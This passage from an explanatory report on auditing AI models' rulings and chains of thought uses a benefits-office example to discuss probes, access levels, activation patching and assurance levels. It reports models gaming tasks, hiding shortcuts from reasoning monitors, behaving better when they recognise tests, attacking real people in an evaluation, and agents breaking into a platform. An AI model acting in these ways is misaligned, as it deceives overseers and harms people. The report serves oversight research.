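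For the first applicant, the pool might contain 200,000 probes, covering every whole-number income from 20,001 to 30,000 in each of 20 wordings. An auditor who had found 2,000 favourable probes in rehearsal would expect only 1% of the selected probes to be among them. The provider could not retrain the model for the selected probes either, because the new weights would not match the commitment.

A tribunal could pick the probes itself. That would convince the tribunal, but others would have to trust that it had not helped either side. If the probes are picked using a public source of randomness, such as a lottery draw or a service that regularly publishes random numbers, anyone can repeat the selection.

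Random selection can't correct a biased pool. If every income in it were above 50,000, the audit would not show what the model does at 22,000, so the verifier has to read the rule that defines the pool. The registration must also specify which draw counts. Otherwise, an auditor could abandon an unfavourable draw and wait for the next one, which would give the same advantage as trying 20 probes and reporting the best.

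### Training the model to pass

The provider can prepare for a kind of test without knowing the exact probes. Suppose it knows that auditors change the yearly income, so it trains the model to refuse any file with a yearly income above 20,000. The model still ignores income that appears only in monthly payslips, but it passes the test whichever yearly incomes the draw selects. The auditor's claim about the yearly figure is true, but a reader would be wrong to apply it to income in general.

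Unpublished probe types are a partial defence, because a provider can't train on a test that doesn't exist yet. The auditor might commit to a set of probes that change only the payslips, run them, and disclose them afterwards. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports a related case. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better at controlling the content of its chain of thought than any current model, but nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark for this ability did not exist.

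The probes don't stay secret for long, because the provider's servers receive them and the verifier has to read them to check the audit. After one or two audits, the auditor should assume that the provider can train on that type of probe and should design a new type.

Training can also improve a score while the property behind it gets worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that was not part of any released model. As Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a solution that earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng quotes these results:

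| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. But if shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The size of the effect may differ in larger runs, but Google treats the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

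This makes a certificate's claims about what the chain of thought mentions more fragile than its claims about how the ruling changes. AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. A model that omits the income from its chain of thought still has to change its ruling to pass a probe of the ruling.

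### When the model recognises the test

A model may also change its ruling only when it detects a test. In one experiment described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The technical report behind this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

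The 96% figure doesn't show how often the model acted differently as a result. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring this. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that an automated judge linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and in 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The judge worked from readouts of the model's internal activity. cheema objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

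One way to find out is to tell the model that it is in a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that offers a tempting shortcut and added a line at the start of the prompt describing it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This changed how often the models took the shortcut:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
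| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice did this work in a couple of days on one artificial task and calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 still exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark, so its good behaviour may be limited to tests that are easy to recognise. *Why do models task game* found a similar effect in another developer's model. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on whether it expected oversight and how capable it took the grader to be.

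A model's bad behaviour in a test can be informative even when the model thinks the setting is simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model calls the setting a simulation in its reasoning.

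Good behaviour in a recognised test is much weaker evidence. In the benefits office, a model that follows the rules should refuse when the income is 22,000, so a model that recognises the probe has reason to refuse even if it doesn't always check incomes. A finding that the ruling depends on income therefore needs more protection against test recognition than a finding that it depends on religion.

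The usual defence is to make tests look like ordinary use. AISI built a tool on top of Petri, an open-source testing program, to simulate realistic working environments. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) also tests directly whether models can distinguish an evaluation from real use, so that readers can judge how realistic the scenarios were.

A test based on a benefit ruling should be easier to make realistic than an invented scenario about sabotage in a laboratory. The auditor can take a real file, change the income, and send it through the office's usual system. If the model handles each application separately, its input won't show that it has received 200 almost identical ones. The provider's software could detect the repetition, so the auditor should spread the probes among real applications. The office must also make sure that no altered file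 leads to a payment.

The auditor can then repeat the audit with a line in each file that identifies it as a test. If the income reduces approvals by 30 points without the line and 87 with it, the model behaves differently when told it is being tested. If the figures are 85 and 87, announcing the test makes little difference, but this result is harder to interpret because the model may have recognised the unlabelled probes too. As a rough check, the auditor could look at how often the model refused real applicants whose income was slightly over the limit.

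### Training models to be consistent

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train models on the kind of relationship that auditors test. Ordinary training scores each response separately. They propose also scoring groups of responses with a consistency function:

φ = 1[R → S] − 1

R is the relation between the inputs, and S is the relation that should hold between the outputs. The bracketed term is 1 if S holds whenever R does, and 0 otherwise. For the benefits model, R might be that two files are identical except that the income in the second is over the limit, and S that the model approves the first and refuses the second. A model that approves both scores −1, and one that responds correctly scores 0. For a control probe, R would be that the files differ only in wording, and S that the rulings match.

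They apply the same idea to chains of thought. The developer finds a factor that the reasoning presents as decisive, changes it in the prompt, and checks whether the new answer matches what the reasoning implied. This test is close to the auditor's probe, so a provider that followed their advice would be openly training on the audit.

They expect such a model to be easier to audit. They also argue that it is often easier for developers to specify how two responses should be related than to specify the right response, and that another model can judge the relationship at scale.

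Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy the function unhelpfully, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A benefits model that referred every case to a caseworker would pass every control probe. They suggest training for consistency and helpfulness together, or training for consistency afterwards with a limit on how far the model can change. But a model that approved everyone and openly described that policy would also be consistent with its explanation, even though its rulings would not depend on income.

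The test for chains of thought has another gap, because it changes only the factors that the reasoning cites. Suppose a loan model's decisions depend on both the debt ratio and the applicant's religion, but its reasoning cites only the debt ratio. The model would pass when the developer changed the debt ratio, and the test would not reveal the effect of religion. To detect that effect, the developer would also have to vary factors that the reasoning does not cite.

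Some evidence suggests that consistency training can make a fault worse. Pres and colleagues cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that it can increase sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, in models that researchers had set up to study such problems. Something similar could happen with benefit rulings. If a model ignores the income and approves 80% of files, training that rewards only agreement between its answers could push it towards approving all of them.

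Pres and colleagues also concede that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, and that a model might learn to look well behaved only under scrutiny. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* summarises a case in which another kind of training substantially reduced covert misbehaviour in reasoning models, but partly because the models recognised that they were being tested. Pres and colleagues argue that deception becomes harder to sustain, and easier for an auditor to expose, as the tests cover a wider range of situations.

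That reply is convincing only if the score measures behaviour. Google's penalty acted on the written reasoning, so the model could avoid it by leaving words out. When the score is based on rulings, the model can improve it only by ruling differently, at least on the training files. If those files present income in payslips, letters and business accounts as well as in the yearly figure, and the model responds correctly to all of them, its rulings depend on income across those files, even though the provider's motive was to pass the audit. But if the training varies only one field, or another model awards the score for a plausible explanation, the score can rise without much change in how the model treats real applicants.

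An auditor can test whether the training carries over to new cases by reserving some probe types that the provider has not used in training. Suppose the effect of income is 90 points on the type the provider trained on. An effect of 85 on a reserved type means the training has carried over, but an effect of 20 means the model has mostly learned to handle the type it was trained on. The certificate should list the types used in training and base its claim on the reserved ones. The reserved probes also have to look like ordinary applications, because a model that recognised both types as tests could score well on both and still approve every real applicant.

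## What auditors are allowed to see

The claims an auditor can certify depend partly on what the provider will reveal. Testing the sample claim about the benefits model requires very little access, because the auditor can submit 200 files and read the rulings to estimate how far approvals fall when the income rises from 18,000 to 22,000. Showing that the income affected the ruling through the written reasoning requires seeing that reasoning, and testing what happened inside the network requires its internal numbers.

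### What each level of access makes possible

| The auditor receives | What the certificate can then include | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Probes, control probes and approval rates | Any claim about the reasoning |
| A summary of the reasoning | The same, with better-chosen probes | Whether the full reasoning mentions a premise |
| The full reasoning | Claims about what the reasoning mentions and, if the auditor can edit it, whether an effect passes through it | Exact probabilities and exact reruns |
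| Token probabilities and fixed seeds | The exact probability of a ruling after a given chain of thought, and reruns with the same random choices | What happens inside the network |
| Internal activations | Tests that change the network's internal numbers | Repeating those tests without the provider |
| The weights | All of these tests, which the verifier can now repeat | Whether the provider uses the same weights for real applicants |

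Auditors who see only a model's answers can still learn about its reasoning by changing the input. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two models score a patient's risk of stroke. Both correctly give 2 points, 1 for high blood pressure and 1 for diabetes. One model found the high blood pressure in the clinical notes. The other guessed it from a raised level of creatinine, a measure of kidney function. The paper concludes that an audit of outputs can't tell the two models apart. That is true for one patient and one run, but an auditor could lower the creatinine to a normal level, leave the notes alone, and run both models again. The first model would still give 2 points, and the second would probably give 1. An auditor who had read the reasoning would know to change the creatinine. One who hadn't might have to change every item in the file in turn.

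By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all giving customers of their main reasoning models a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. Auditors can use a summary to come up with probes, as they can with the full text, but it is poor evidence of what the reasoning contains. If the summary doesn't mention the applicant's income, an auditor can't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summary left it out.

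An auditor who can see token probabilities needs fewer runs. To measure the effect that passes through the text, the auditor needs the probability of "eligible" when the model is given the original file followed by reasoning it wrote for an income of 22,000. One run gives this figure if token probabilities are visible; otherwise the auditor has to estimate it from repeated completions, and by Hoeffding's inequality even 100 of these leave a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Even with token probabilities, the auditor has to sample many chains of thought to estimate the overall approval rate, because the model may reason differently each time.

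*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. It proposes that even a basic audit of a leading company should include access to chains of thought and logits, the raw scores from which the software calculates token probabilities. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study everything in the table. Much of the research on activations therefore uses small open models, and its results may not hold for the larger commercial models that an office would probably buy.

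### Why providers withhold reasoning

Competitors can use a model's full reasoning to train a cheaper imitation, a process called distillation. In *TRUST*, an earlier version of the same proposal, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) warn that publishing reasoning for audit creates this danger and could also help people extract sensitive training data. In the benefits office, the reasoning might also repeat personal details from the applicant's file. Brundage and colleagues add that privacy law, trade secrets and export controls can restrict what a company may share, and that even the text a model produces can be sensitive in fields such as nuclear technology.

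These are good reasons not to publish the reasoning, but they don't justify hiding it from an auditor who has agreed to keep it confidential. Secrecy also protects a provider from embarrassing findings, and an outsider can't easily tell which motive the provider is acting on. Brundage and colleagues recommend that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

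Companies already have ways to share secrets with outsiders. During a merger, for example, a "clean team" may read confidential documents in an isolated digital environment while the people who make commercial decisions stay out. An AI auditor could similarly work at the provider's offices or on a locked-down computer. Brundage and colleagues also want the environment to prevent the provider from watching the tests, which would help keep unpublished probes secret. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried such a system with Anthropic and AISI, using protected NVIDIA chips, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

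Confidential access helps the auditor more than the verifier, because the tribunal would still receive a report about reasoning it couldn't read. The auditor could include a hash of each chain of thought in the certificate. An expert appointed by the tribunal could later read the originals under the same confidentiality terms and use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed them.

### Splitting the reasoning among reviewers

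TRUST would let many people review an AI's reasoning while showing each of them only part of it. A language model first breaks the chain of thought into segments and arranges them in a graph with five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations. The system sends simple calculations to ordinary software, other segments to language models, and the hardest ones to human experts. Each reviewer commits to a vote before anyone reveals theirs, so nobody can copy another's vote. The system combines the votes on each segment, then uses the segment results to reach a verdict on the whole chain. A public blockchain records the votes, and the text is stored elsewhere.

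Huang and colleagues tested the method on 200 chains of thought for which the correct verdicts were known:

| Votes deliberately reversed | TRUST | Majority vote of language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.7% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 64.9% |
| 20% | 63.4% | 61.4% |

The TRUST paper states that TRUST's advantage grows as more votes are corrupted, but the reported advantage shrinks from 3.7 percentage points to 2.0. In another test, TRUST was right only 34.1% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B alone was right 60.9% of the time but strongly favoured reasoning it had written. A trial with people gave better results, though it involved only 15 doctoral students and 10 school-level maths problems.

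Huang and colleagues also calculate that honest reviewers would make money and dishonest ones would lose it. In their example, a human reviewer earns 6 for a correct vote and has up to a 50% chance of losing 8 for a wrong one. An honest reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time earns at least:

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 per segment

However, Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of reasoning segments are correct. An auditor who approved every segment unread would be right that often, and by the same calculation would earn between 3 and 4.5. The researchers recognise that this kind of cheating can be profitable and suggest planting segments with known errors to catch it.

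The privacy claim also needs more evidence. The main experiments measure accuracy, bias and resistance to dishonest votes, but not whether reviewers who pooled their segments could reconstruct the reasoning. The later version of the proposal includes a commercialisation strategy, so its authors may have a financial interest in the system.

Even a perfect split review wouldn't establish premise dependence, because the reviewers see text from only one run. Split review suits the narrower task of scoring whether the reasoning mentions the income. Reviewers can score most sentences separately, although they might miss a reference such as "the figure above".

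### Activation patching and its placebo

If the provider gives access to activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes for each token at each layer, the auditor can run a different kind of test, such as activation patching. The auditor runs the model on one input, replaces some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and lets the model continue. If the answer's probability changes, the replaced activations were affecting it.

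Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used this technique to test whether models rely on their reasoning. They ran each question with reasoning and without it, then copied activations from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning tokens in the other run. Any patch can disrupt a network, so they also made a placebo patch, which replaced activations at the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. They repeated the placebo several times and averaged the results. For each layer:

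reasoning drop = log P(answer) − log P(answer after patching the reasoning)

placebo drop = log P(answer) − log P(answer after the placebo patch)

index = (reasoning drop − placebo drop) / (reasoning drop + placebo drop)

They count a negative drop or a negative index as zero, and set the index to zero if the two drops are too small to measure reliably. An index of 1 means that only the reasoning patch had an effect. Here are three imaginary results for the benefits model, which normally gives "eligible" a probability of 90%:

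| What happens | After patching the reasoning | After the placebo patch | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning matters most | 30% | 80% | 0.81 |
| Any patch causes the same damage | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| The reasoning patch has a tiny effect | 89.9% | 90% | 1 |

The last row has the highest index even though the reasoning hardly affects the answer, because the index measures how specific the effect is to the reasoning tokens, not how large it is. A certificate should therefore also report both drops.

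Sathyanarayanan and colleagues tested eleven small open models on 20 questions from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Some of the results were:

| Model | Average index across layers | Share of layers with an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 0.1% |
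| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0% |

In most models, the effect was concentrated in a few layers. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large, and Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude from this that training a model to reason makes it rely more on its reasoning. This is weak evidence, since Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also have a reasoning mode and scored close to zero. The figures for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

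More seriously, the models had not written the reasoning. For StrategyQA, the reasoning consisted of facts, smaller questions and evidence from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step." The experiment therefore tested whether models used material in the prompt, not whether they relied on their own chains of thought.

On ten questions about common misconceptions, the index was close to zero almost every time. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe this as a near-total bypass of the reasoning, but those prompts contained no reasoning to bypass, only the sentence "Let's think step by step." The prompts for 20 school maths problems did contain worked solutions, and the index ranged from 0 (for five problems) to 0.87. The model in that test was DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot from Microsoft. Given only the question, it assigned each correct answer a probability below 1%.

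A low index can also be misleading when the method works as intended. Suppose that by layer 10 the network has copied "the income is within the limit" from the reasoning tokens to the position where it will write the ruling. Patching the reasoning tokens at layer 20 would then change nothing, even though the model had used them. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a low index does not necessarily mean the model ignored the reasoning.

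An auditor could adapt the technique to test a premise by copying the activations at the income figure from a run at 22,000 into a run at 18,000. The two files would differ only in that figure and the payslips, so the positions should line up if corresponding numbers have the same token count. They don't line up when only one run includes reasoning. The patched run would show which layers carry the effect.

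### Checking internal tests without the weights

A verifier can check part of a patching experiment without access to the model. The auditor would hand over the prompts, the patched positions and layers, and the log-probabilities before and after every patch, including each placebo. The verifier could then recalculate the index and see from the prompts alone, for example, that the questions about misconceptions came with no reasoning.

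Like saved replies, the records can't show that the log-probabilities came from the model. To confirm that they did, the verifier needs an expert with access to the weights, a run on trusted hardware or a zero-knowledge proof. Any of these would have to cover the patch, because a proof of an ordinary run shows only what the unmodified network computed.

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, which would be easier for a tribunal to read. Anthropic uses such tools in monitors for its commercial service. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is more credible because Anthropic has a commercial interest in its tools looking good. If a tool translates the benefits model's activity as "thinking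 about the caseworker's note", the auditor should delete the note, rerun the file, and certify the result of the rerun.

### When the reasoning is never written

Some experimental models reason without producing text. In a design called Coconut, the model feeds its final activations back into itself for several steps before answering, instead of turning them into a token each time. Another design, CODI, trains a model to imitate the activations of one that does reason in words. Both produce latent reasoning, lists of numbers that nobody can read as sentences.

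Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, examined versions of both designs built on GPT-2, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B. Each model took six latent steps. The researchers replaced the numbers at one step with zeros, let the model continue, and counted how often the answer changed. For several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to school maths problems. On common-sense questions, it mostly changed less than 10% of the answers.

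Some steps mattered much more than others. However, a list of zeros may be unlike anything the network normally produces, so some answers may have changed because the patch damaged the calculation rather than because the step mattered. A placebo like the one Sathyanarayanan and colleagues used would help separate the two explanations.

Li and colleagues then traced how a change at one step affected the later ones. In models that reason in text, each step mainly influenced the next, but in the latent models the influence often skipped steps. In Coconut, it tended to jump from an early step straight to the last. An auditor therefore couldn't assume that latent steps form a chain. Nakamura's cascade filter, which treats a change as indirect if the step just before it also changed, would be unreliable for these models.

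If the model's reasoning were latent, the auditor could no longer edit its sentences or report in the certificate what it mentions, and would need access to the model's activations to test whether an effect passes through a particular step. The probe at 22,000 would work as before, because it uses only the file and the ruling. Claims about the ruling would therefore become more valuable relative to claims about the text.

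### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They have whole companies in mind, not single rulings:

| Level | Typical length | Typical access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, chains of thought, logits and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
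| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, and staff interviews | Problems in anything not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They say companies can already commission AAL-1 audits, and they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when they wrote, but they suggested that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. They estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more.

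In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor checks that the tested model is the one in use, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' outputs, and reruns some of the company's tests. A benefits tribunal with only an AAL-1 report could not be sure that the audited model was the one that ruled on the applicant's claim.

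The assurance level describes how much the auditor could find out. How much of that others can confirm depends on the certificate, so a high level doesn't replace the records. An AAL-3 auditor might know almost everything about a company and still publish only a conclusion, which the tribunal would have to trust. If an auditor with modest access hands over 200 replies, each with evidence tying it to the model, the tribunal has something to check.

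### Results that expire

An audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because providers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want every result to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the result should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone reviews it.

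For the benefits office, the certificate should also name the version of the scheme's rules. Suppose the government raises the income limit from 20,000 to 23,000. An applicant who earns 22,000 is now eligible, so the old probe no longer tests anything useful, even if the provider hasn't changed the model.

Claims about the model as it was on a particular date don't expire in this way. For example, later updates can't falsify the claim "The ruling of 3 March depended on the applicant's income". An update could falsify "The office's system takes income into account", because that claim is about the present.

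Brundage and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new audit. They suggest monitoring the fastest-changing parts automatically and reviewing slower ones, such as company governance, once or twice a year. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, describes a new service for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). If a provider updated its model every month, quarterly tests would miss some versions. The benefits office could instead rerun a small set of registered probes after each update, and order a full audit if approval rates moved by more than an agreed amount.

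Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available when Nakamura reran the audit with corrected prompts. The model's saved replies answered the faulty prompts, so only someone with access to Anthropic's copy of the weights can find out how it would have responded to the corrected ones.

Saved records let a verifier check the tests an auditor ran, but not run new ones. If the auditor tested only the effect of income, and a rejected applicant argues that the real reason was the caseworker's note, the tribunal needs the model itself to test that claim. A provider that doesn't want to keep the old weights and software until the deadline for appeals could deposit them with an independent custodian. The certificate should record the deadline so that everyone knows how long further tests will be possible.

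### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on the provider for money or access has a reason to avoid awkward findings. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but that this isn't enough, because a critical auditor may not be hired again. They point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. Their recommendations include:

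- no shares in the audited company for the lead auditor, and disclosure of any held by other members of the team
- no heavy reliance on one client, which other professions often define as 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees
- a waiting period for people who move between auditing firms and the companies they audit
- new payment arrangements, with progress towards them by the end of 2026

The 10% and 15% limits may be hard to apply when only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. There are also few experts, and many of them own shares in those companies.

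Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and some of these organisations would gain work if audits became common. Desai makes similar recommendations, and Schellman sells the kind of accredited AI assessment that Desai wants companies to use. Neither source is neutral about how much auditing there should be, though their arguments may still be right, and they recommend disclosing conflicts of interest.

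Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of it, which shows how much the terms of an audit matter. METR also investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It concluded in August that their main motive seemed to be finding out how an evaluation was scored. Even when the investigator is independent, outsiders can't check a finding about motive from a published summary. They would need the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning.

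### What governments and companies have agreed

Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord each company should have four things: internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the process.

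The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is also voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

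Desai's main criticism is that the accord doesn't specify who may act as an auditor, what counts as independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An audit firm might even assess controls it had helped design.

None of the four parts specifically covers the records behind an individual answer. An external auditor could decide that a company's controls work without reading a chain of thought or rerunning a benefit ruling. Some auditors may ask for reasoning records, but the accord doesn't require a company to provide them, and it gives a tribunal no right to see them.

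The other measures don't fill this gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to hire any. Duball reports that state legislatures have otherwise focused on narrower subjects, particularly chatbots and automated decision-making. Laws on automated decisions are the most likely to help a benefits applicant, but a right to an explanation would not by itself give anyone the records needed to test that explanation.

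*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the federal government access to models for up to 30 days before release. Access before release can't show how a model decided someone's case months later.

For now, the benefits office's best chance to get auditors what they need is its contract with the provider. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require auditing when they buy AI, especially for high-stakes uses. The office could insist on full reasoning records for each ruling, access for an auditor that the provider doesn't choose, notice of every update, and a copy of the model that stays available until the time for appeals has passed.

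## A worked certificate and its cost

If the office's contract gives an auditor this kind of access, the auditor can put together a complete certificate for the first applicant, who earns 18,000 and whose application the model approved on 3 March. All the numbers here are illustrative. The auditor runs each version of the file 20 times instead of 100 and raises the income to 26,000 instead of 22,000. Because 20 runs support only a modest claim, the auditor claims that approvals fall by at least 20 percentage points, rather than at least 50.

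The auditor submits the original file 20 times. For each of the five premises, the auditor then runs 20 probes that make the premise unfavourable and 20 control probes that only reword it. The total is 20 + 5 × (20 + 20) = 220 runs.

### The twelve fields

| Field | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Raising the yearly income from 18,000 to 26,000 lowers this file's approval rate by at least 20 points, at 90% confidence |
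| Model identity | A commitment to the weights, matching the receipt for the ruling of 3 March |
| Settings | Temperature, software version, the office's standing instructions, and 220 random seeds fixed in advance |
| Original runs | The file and 20 replies |
| Probes | Five altered files, with 20 replies to each |
| Control probes | Five reworded files, with 20 replies to each |
| Normalisation code | A program that accepts only "eligible" or "not eligible" as the last line of a reply |
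| Statistics | 19 of 20 approvals originally, 2 of 20 at 26,000 and 19 of 20 with the income reworded |
| Excluded runs | Three pilot runs, with their replies |
| Evidence of origin | A signed receipt for every run, and a zero-knowledge proof for any run the verifier picks |
| Trusted base | The provider's honesty about runs without a proof, the cryptography, the checker, the independence of the runs, and the auditor's judgement that the rewordings kept their meaning |
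| Expiry | The claim about 3 March doesn't lapse, but the provider keeps the model only until the deadline for appeals |

The Universal Assurance Card, which Koomullil proposes as a record to accompany each answer from a model, has some similar fields. It records one of four verdicts (certified, partial, residue or abstain), along with scope, freshness and provenance. Koomullil has specified the card in Lean but has not yet compiled the specification. A separately published policy determines whether a particular user should accept the card. The same division suits the benefits office. The checker determines whether the records support a fall of 20 points, and the tribunal decides whether that fall matters to the appeal.

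The settings should also rule out stored replies. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a proposed system for proving the replies of commercial models, notes that a provider could save money by returning a saved answer to a repeated request without customers noticing. An audit consists largely of repeated requests, so 20 replies could be one reply copied 20 times, and the margin of error would be meaningless. Song's design attaches a fresh number to each request to prevent this, and an auditor could do the same.

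Exclusions need their own field because small choices about them change the results. Nakamura left 17 of GPT-4o's reasoning steps out of the main scores because they matched nothing in the correct proofs. Eleven dependencies had no matching step from the model, and Nakamura counted them only in a separate worst-case score. Two of the published tables treat unstable records differently, which changes the same method's F1 score from 0.806 to 0.802. Readers know about these small differences only because Nakamura reported them.

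### Running the checker

The checker goes through the certificate in eight steps:

1. It hashes every file and compares the results with the hashes in the signed receipts.
2. It confirms that the auditor registered the claim, the seeds and the normalisation code before the first counted run.
3. It compares the provider's log with the certificate. The log has 223 entries, which match the 220 counted runs and 3 pilot runs.
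4. It compares each altered file with the original. In the income probes, only the yearly income and the payslips may differ.
5. It confirms that every receipt names the same weights and settings as the receipt for the ruling of 3 March.
6. It runs the normalisation code on all 220 replies.
7. It counts the approvals and calculates the effect.
8. It compares the effect with the threshold, then displays the trusted base and the expiry date.

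These are the counts from step 7:

| Premise | Alteration | Approvals in 20 probes | Approvals in 20 control probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | From 18,000 to 26,000 | 2 | 19 |
| Savings | From under the ceiling to over it | 3 | 18 |
| District | From inside to outside | 1 | 20 |
| Existing benefit | From not receiving it to receiving it | 2 | 19 |
| Age | From 34 to 16 | 17 | 19 |

By Hoeffding's inequality, each observed rate from 20 runs is within about 0.30 of the true rate, with 95% confidence. The checker takes the worst case for both rates:

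observed difference = 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85

margin for each rate = √(ln 40 / 40) ≈ 0.304

lower limit = (0.95 − 0.304) − (0.10 + 0.304) ≈ 0.24

Each margin fails at most 5% of the time, so the chance that either fails is at most 10%. The true effect is therefore at least 24 points with 90% joint confidence, so the checker accepts the claim of 20 points. Comparing the probes with the control probes also gives 24 points, so the change in wording can't explain the whole fall. Using all three rates lowers the joint confidence to 85%.

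If the auditor had registered a single margin for the difference, the same records would support a stronger claim, that the difference is at least 42 points at 95% confidence. Separate margins weaken the claim about the difference, but they give the tribunal a plausible range for each rate. The auditor has to register the method along with the claim.

The certificate does not cover the other four premises. To cover all five at 90% joint confidence, the margin for each rate would have to widen to about 0.35. The lower limit for income would then be 16 points, which is too low to support the claim.

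Approvals fell from 19 to 17 when the applicant's age was changed to 16, but the margins are so wide that the true fall could be as much as 45 points, so the auditor can't report that the model ignores age. The auditor can conclude from the same 17 approvals, at 95% confidence, that the model approves this file more than half the time when the applicant is 16. The office would want to know that, though the auditor should label it as an unregistered finding.

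### Tampering with the certificate

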